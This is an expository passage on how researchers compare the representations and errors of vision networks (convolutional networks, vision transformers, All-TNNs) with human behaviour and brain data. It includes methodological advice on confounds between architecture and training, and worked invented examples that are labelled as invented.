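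Mahner and colleagues' 2026 results are a further difficulty for the idea that shared features dominate every network. A dimension's universality had almost no relation to how much it contributed to the network's own similarity table (a typical correlation of 0.08). If shared features were dominant, this correlation should be high. Chen and Bonner did find that universal components tend to be the strong ones, but they kept every component. Mahner and colleagues kept only 50 dimensions per network, so their comparison may have left out weak dimensions.

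People and networks can also arrive at similar judgments through different features. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* compares people with a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. The researchers used VICE to find the dimensions behind people's odd-one-out choices and behind 20 million choices calculated from the network's activations. They found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for VGG-16, and the two resulting similarity tables correlated at 0.55.

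People's dimensions were mostly semantic, such as being an animal or food. Many of the network's were visual, such as being round or green, or a mix of visual and semantic. Even dimensions that seemed to correspond could differ. The network's animal dimension, for example, had low values for some animals and high values for cages and mesh. In many triplets, people and the network made the same choice for different reasons, a difference that odd-one-out accuracy can't detect.

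Four other networks also relied more on visual dimensions than people do, though CLIP did so less than the others. This is compatible with the finding that the most universal dimensions are semantic, because networks can share semantic dimensions with one another and with people while giving their visual ones more weight than people do. Reproducing 95% of VGG-16's match with human judgments took 40 of its dimensions, so the small number that suffices for RSA with fMRI data isn't enough for behaviour.

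### Simple neighbourhoods

The last explanation concerns the shape of a representation. Yu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models*, estimated intrinsic dimensionality, which Demircan and colleagues had linked to people's choices in learning tasks, within small neighbourhoods of similar images. For an image whose $j$-th nearest neighbour is at distance $T_j$, the estimate from $K$ neighbours is

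$$\left[\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j=1}^{K-1}\log\frac{T_K}{T_j}\right]^{-1}$$

With three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 4, the estimate is about 1. With distances of 3, 3.5 and 4, it is about 5, because the nearest neighbours in a space with many directions tend to be almost equally far away. Real estimates use many more neighbours and average over images.

In a group of ConvNeXts, networks with a lower local dimension classified ImageNet better, were more similar to the best classifier and predicted fMRI responses better. These relationships were weaker when local dimension was measured over larger neighbourhoods. This may be why the 2024 brain survey, which estimated dimensionality over the whole representation, found no relationship between dimensionality and brain prediction.

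If this account is right, a change of design will affect the match with the brain only if it changes the local dimension. Yu and colleagues tested 51 networks from four architecture families and found no systematic difference in local dimension between the families. Networks from the same family were still much more similar to one another than to other networks. Architecture clearly affected the representations, but it did not change the property associated with brain prediction. The evidence about transformers is limited because only three of the 51 networks were vision transformers.

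Larger training sets lowered the local dimension of the ConvNeXts and improved their predictions of brain activity, which fits the evidence that training data matter. Networks with more parameters also had a lower local dimension. But size, data, accuracy and local dimension changed together, and Yu and colleagues did not vary local dimension on its own, so the lower dimension could be a cause of the better match or just another result of better training.

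## How to read a study that compares architectures

Claims such as "transformers see more like humans than convolutional networks do" often rest on comparisons of networks that differ in more than architecture. An invented example shows how much the other differences can matter. Suppose researchers train a convolutional network and a transformer on ImageNet, then train another copy of each on a large collection of web images, and get these alignment scores.

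| | ImageNet | Web images |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Transformer | 0.46 | 0.56 |

When both networks learn from the same images, the transformer scores only 0.01 higher than the convolutional network, while training on web images instead of ImageNet adds 0.10 to either network's score. Someone who compares only the convolutional network trained on ImageNet with the transformer trained on web images will find a gap of 0.11 and may credit it to the transformer's design, although training data accounts for 0.10 of it. Separating the two effects requires at least one more score, from either the convolutional network trained on web images or the transformer trained on ImageNet.

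### Four transformers and one ResNet

*Are Convolutional Neural Networks or Transformers more like human vision?* (Tuli, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2021) avoided this mistake by comparing networks trained on the same images, from ImageNet-21K and standard ImageNet. The networks were a ResNet-50 and four vision transformers from *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced that architecture.

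The test used pictures with conflicting shape and texture, sorted into 16 categories, and the correct answer was the shape. Tuli and colleagues compared the networks' errors with people's in three ways. One was Cohen's kappa, the measure of error consistency described earlier. The other two compare how errors are distributed. If $p$ lists the share of a person's errors of each type, $q$ does the same for a network, and $m$ is the average of the two lists, the Jensen-Shannon distance is

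$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \frac{1}{2}\sum_i q_i \log\frac{q_i}{m_i}}$$

It is zero when the two distributions are identical and largest when they don't overlap at all. The class-wise version has 16 types of error, one for each correct category. The inter-class version also separates errors by which wrong answer was given, which makes $16 \times 15 = 240$ types.

If a person and a network each make ten errors, five on cats and five on cars, the class-wise distance between them is zero. But the inter-class distance is as large as it can be if the person called the cats dogs and the cars trucks, while the network called the cats ovens and the cars bottles.

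The transformers were closer to people on kappa and on the class-wise distance, but the ResNet was closer on the inter-class distance. So the transformers were more like people in where they made errors, while the ResNet was more like people in which wrong answers it gave. Tuli and colleagues conclude that transformers are "largely more consistent with human errors", which is fair in the sense that they were closer on two of these three measures.

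However, the results in the transformers' favour are not independent. The transformers also had a higher shape bias, which helps a network get more of these pictures right. Among the networks tested, those with higher accuracy on these pictures also tended to have a lower class-wise distance. Shape bias alone could therefore explain several of the results.

The study matched the training images but not the model size or the training recipe. Even the smallest of the four transformers has more than three times as many parameters as the ResNet-50. The difference in recipe is a serious concern because Hermann and colleagues more than tripled a ResNet-50's shape bias by changing the recipe alone.

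A follow-up experiment by Tuli and colleagues also shows the influence of training. They trained the ResNet and the smallest transformer further on ImageNet pictures they had rotated, blurred, recoloured or otherwise altered. Shape bias rose in both networks, but the ResNet's errors became less like people's, as measured by kappa and inter-class distance, and the transformer's did not change significantly. A stronger preference for shape evidently doesn't guarantee more human-like errors. The experiment is weaker evidence about architecture, because the two networks' training settings also differed. According to the paper, the transformer had a learning rate of 0.3 and made 100 passes through the images, while the ResNet had a learning rate of 0.03 and made 5,000 passes.

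The study shows that four related transformers matched humans more closely than one ResNet did in which pictures they got wrong. Because it included only one ResNet, it can't show how much convolutional networks differ from one another. Xu and colleagues later compared 31 networks, grouping distorted pictures by how much the distortion lowered human accuracy. Convolutional networks made more human-like errors on mildly distorted pictures, and transformers did so on severely distorted ones. Xu and colleagues say it remains unclear whether training contributes to the differences between families. Their transformer group also includes EfficientNet, a convolutional network trained on a larger dataset than most of the others.

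### A brain-like design from 2025

*End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (Lu, Doerig and colleagues, 2025) is a more carefully controlled case. A convolutional network reuses the same filters across the image, whereas the brain doesn't copy connections from one place to another. Neighbouring neurons in visual cortex also tend to respond to similar things. The researchers therefore designed the all-topographic neural network, or All-TNN. Each unit learns its own weights and has a place on a flat sheet, and an extra term in the training objective penalises differences between the weights of neighbouring units.

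The researchers tested whether All-TNNs, like people, recognise objects better in some positions than in others. Thirty people saw 80 objects from 16 categories, each for 40 milliseconds at one of 25 positions on a screen. For each category, the researchers then mapped how accurate people were at each position.

The first measure correlates these maps with the corresponding maps for a network. A network could score well on it just by being better at the centre of the image, whatever the object. The second measure therefore tests whether the maps differ between categories in the same way for networks and people. Like RSA, it uses a table of how dissimilar each pair of maps is.

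The table shows both correlations. The All-TNN in it has the middle of three strengths of the smoothness term.

| Network | Change from the row above | Accuracy maps | Differences between categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | | 0.096 | 0.020 |
| Locally connected | Separate weights at every position | 0.235 | 0.081 |
| All-TNN | Smoothness term in the objective | 0.306 | 0.185 |
| Noise ceiling | | 0.869 | 0.667 |

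The middle network makes this a much better experiment than a comparison of the first and third alone. The first and second rows differ in architecture, and the second and third differ in objective. On the accuracy maps, architecture accounts for 0.139 of the total gain of 0.210, or about two thirds. On the second measure, it accounts for 0.061 of 0.165, and the objective accounts for the larger part. So calling the All-TNN a more human-like *architecture* is only partly right.

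The fourth cell of this two-by-two, a convolutional network with the smoothness term, has to stay empty. An earlier version of the paper, Lu, Doerig and colleagues (2023), explains that the term can't be applied to convolutional networks, so the study's convolutional network learned from the classification objective alone.

The networks were well matched in other respects. All three kinds had the same number of units and the same filter sizes, and the researchers trained five copies of each on EcoSet with the same settings. The locally connected network and the All-TNN have many more separate weights because they don't reuse any, but this is hard to avoid in a test of weight reuse. The convolutional networks classified 43% of EcoSet's test images correctly and the All-TNNs 36%, so better object recognition can't explain the result.

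The advantage also depends on training in other ways. With SimCLR's objective instead of labels, the All-TNN still reached 0.271 on the accuracy maps, but its score on the second measure fell to −0.014. SimCLR also needed much stronger image augmentation, so the objective may not be the only cause of the drop. When Lu and colleagues shifted all the training images towards the bottom right, the resulting All-TNN matched people's accuracy maps significantly less well, so part of the design's benefit depends on training with objects in their natural positions.

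The result is good evidence that reusing filters everywhere stops a network from acquiring human-like position biases. Convolutional networks were likely to do badly on this test, since they detect the same features at every position by design. The result doesn't show that All-TNNs match people more closely in judging which objects are similar.

### Questions to ask

*Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) gives general advice on designing and interpreting such comparisons. The evidence in the preceding sections suggests six questions to ask about studies of architecture.

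*Did the networks learn from the same images, with the same objective and recipe?* If not, any of these differences could have produced the gap. *Pixels over Symbols* (2026), for example, tested small networks that made decisions from the output of a larger vision network, and the family of the vision network affected the match with human behaviour more than its size did. But one family consisted of ConvNeXts trained on labels and the other of transformers with CLIP-style training, so the paper states that the comparison isolates neither architecture nor objective. Muttenthaler and colleagues similarly warn that the families in their plot of network size come from different sources with different training, so only networks within one family are directly comparable.

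*Did the researchers train several copies of each network?* *Individual differences among deep neural network models* compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Their representations differed significantly, by about as much as those of networks trained on different kinds of input. Two copies with different representations can still match people equally well, but a study that trains only one copy of each design can't test whether they do.

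*Is the gap larger than the spread within one architecture?* Two ResNet-152s in Muttenthaler and colleagues' survey differed by 4.4 points in odd-one-out accuracy, so a two-point gap between a ResNet and a transformer would mean little. The history of classification accuracy also shows that a single network represents its architecture family poorly.

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) reported that vision transformers needed only a quarter to half as much computation as ResNets to reach the same performance with the same training images. *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) then introduced ConvNeXt, a convolutional network that did as well as or better than Swin transformers of similar size, even after training on a larger dataset. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Smith, Brock and colleagues trained another convolutional design, NFNet, on a very large labelled collection,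 and it matched the accuracy reported for vision transformers trained with a similar amount of computation. The 2020 paper had found a real gap between transformers and ResNets, which many people had taken for a gap between transformers and convolutional networks in general.

*How did the researchers choose the layer, and which of its activations did they use?* These choices can matter more than the architecture. *Do Vision Model See Like the Brain?* (Baghel, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) used six convolutional networks and two transformers to predict EEG recordings from ten people. Each layer of a vision transformer contains a list of activations for every image patch and one extra list, the class token, which often serves as a summary of the image. CLIP's ResNet-50 reached a correlation of 0.659. CLIP's transformer reached 0.476 with only the class token from each layer, but 0.640 when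 all the patches were included. Leaving out the patches therefore accounted for nearly nine tenths of the apparent effect of architecture.

The ranking also changes with the choice of layers. DINOv2 scores slightly higher than AlexNet when each network is represented by its best single layer (0.660 against 0.654), but lower when all layers are combined (0.656 against 0.677). Baghel and colleagues base their main conclusion on the deepest layers, where the transformers continued to predict later brain responses and the convolutional networks did not. They attribute this difference to architecture. The two CLIP networks support that explanation, because they share a training objective and only the transformer, not the ResNet-50, continued to predict the later responses. But this comparison has only one network of each kind, and the whole study has only two transformers.

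*Does the result hold on a second measure?* *Beyond accuracy* (2020) found that the recurrent network CORnet-S, once called the best available model of the ventral stream, behaved much like an ordinary ResNet-50 when tested for error consistency with people. Readers who knew only the earlier assessment could naturally have credited the network's recurrent connections. Tuli and colleagues' results even reversed between measures. A result that appears on only one measure can still be correct, but the claim should then be limited to what that measure captures, such as position biases, rather than extended to human vision as a whole.

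A study that compares architectures at only one training set size can't show whether a gap between them is permanent or only reflects how quickly each design learns. Some convolutional designs, for example, clearly lead transformers after training on a thousand images but lose most of that lead by a million.

Even a study that passes all these tests can leave open whether the design is needed. Earlier work had suggested that feedback connections were necessary for certain visual reasoning tasks, but one of Funke and colleagues' case studies suggests that they might not be. If a network with some brain-like feature matches people well, the feature may be enough for the match, but a network without it might match them just as well after different training.

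### When a study finds no effect of architecture

Studies that find no effect of architecture deserve the same scrutiny. A non-significant difference may mean that architecture has no effect, or that the study was too small or its measure too insensitive to detect one. For example, suppose each of the four invented scores at the start of this section has a standard error of 0.04, perhaps because of random starting weights. The table shows the average effect of each factor under this assumption, with its 95% confidence interval.

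| | Estimate | 95% interval | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of training data | 0.10 | 0.02 to 0.18 | Yes |
| Effect of architecture | 0.01 | −0.07 to 0.09 | No |
| Difference between the two effects | 0.09 | −0.02 to 0.20 | No |

The architecture effect could be as large as 0.09, and the difference between it and the data effect is not significant, so these results don't show that data matters and architecture doesn't. To conclude that one factor matters more than another, researchers have to test the difference between their effects. It isn't enough that one effect is significant and the other isn't. The confidence interval is more informative than whether an effect is significant. In Mahner and colleagues' comparison of 64 networks, for example, the interval for the share of variation in universality explained by architecture ran from zero to more than a quarter.

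*Limits to visual representational correspondence* (Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, 2021) used RSA to compare 14 convolutional networks with human fMRI responses. The results were similar whatever the architecture, whether or not the network was recurrent, and however it had been trained. Anyone who takes this as proof that architecture is unimportant would therefore have to say the same about training. None of the networks fully captured how higher visual areas represent real objects, so they may all lack something that a very different design, or very different training, would provide.

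Surveys are especially likely to miss unconventional designs. Researchers publish the architectures that classify images well, and surveys collect what has been published, so they cover a small and carefully selected part of all possible architectures. The choice among ResNets, DenseNets and vision transformers may make little difference because each of them already does what is needed. Less conventional designs can reveal larger effects. Untrained fully connected networks predicted brain responses much less well than untrained convolutional ones, and in Lu and colleagues' experiment, giving up shared filters more than doubled the correlation with people's accuracy maps. A finding that architecture has little effect therefore applies only to the architectures people use.

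The training recipe can create a false difference between architectures or hide a real one. A design that is better suited to matching human vision may score no higher than another if the recipe was developed for the other. Using identical settings, as Lu and colleagues did, doesn't fully solve this, because the same settings are seldom equally good for both. Tuning each design separately is fairer in that respect, but the recipe then varies along with the architecture. A reasonable compromise is to give each design the same number of trial runs to find good settings, and to report how much its score varied across those runs.

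Comparisons of training data can also be confounded. In the invented example, web images added 0.10 to both scores. A real web collection would probably also be larger than ImageNet, have captions instead of category labels, and require a longer training run. Part of the 0.10 could then come from the number of images, the objective or the amount of training. Even a well-controlled comparison can favour one training set if the test pictures resemble it, as may have happened in both directions with EcoSet and ImageNet. Different training recipes are as good a reason to reject a data effect as an architecture effect.

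### When the effect of one factor depends on the other

In the first invented table, web images raise both networks' scores by the same amount, and the transformer has the same small lead in both columns. Real results are often less consistent. A second invented example uses a small and a large set of training images.

| | Small set | Large set | Gain from more images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.15 |
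| Transformer | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Transformer's lead | −0.20 | 0.01 | |

The effects of architecture and training data depend on each other here, which is called an interaction. With the small set, choosing the convolutional network raises the score by 0.20, which is more than that network would gain from the additional images. With the large set, the choice makes almost no difference. There is therefore no single answer here to whether architecture or data matters more.

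Averages don't settle whether data or architecture matters more, because they depend on which training sets the researchers included. Here the average gain from more images is about 0.26, and the convolutional network's average lead is about 0.10. If the researchers replaced the large set with one only slightly bigger than the small set, the gain would shrink and the lead would grow. If nearly every network in a survey has learned from a million photographs or more, the survey in effect compares architectures only under the conditions in the right-hand column.

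Researchers cannot divide the transformer's 0.56 into a share due to its architecture and a share due to its images, because neither produces a score without the other. They can divide the difference between two networks' scores, but when architecture and images interact, the shares depend on which one changes first. For example, the convolutional network trained on the small set scores 0.16 less than the transformer trained on the large set. Starting from the convolutional network, changing the images first adds 0.15, and then changing the architecture adds 0.01. Changing the architecture first lowers the score by 0.20, and then changing the images adds 0.36.

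A ranking of factors is therefore meaningful only when stated with the architectures, the number and kind of images, the objectives and the measure it covers. The same is true of a claim that one design is more human-like. For example, the All-TNN's advantage was largest with category labels and with training images that showed objects in their usual places, so a full description of the finding has to include both conditions.
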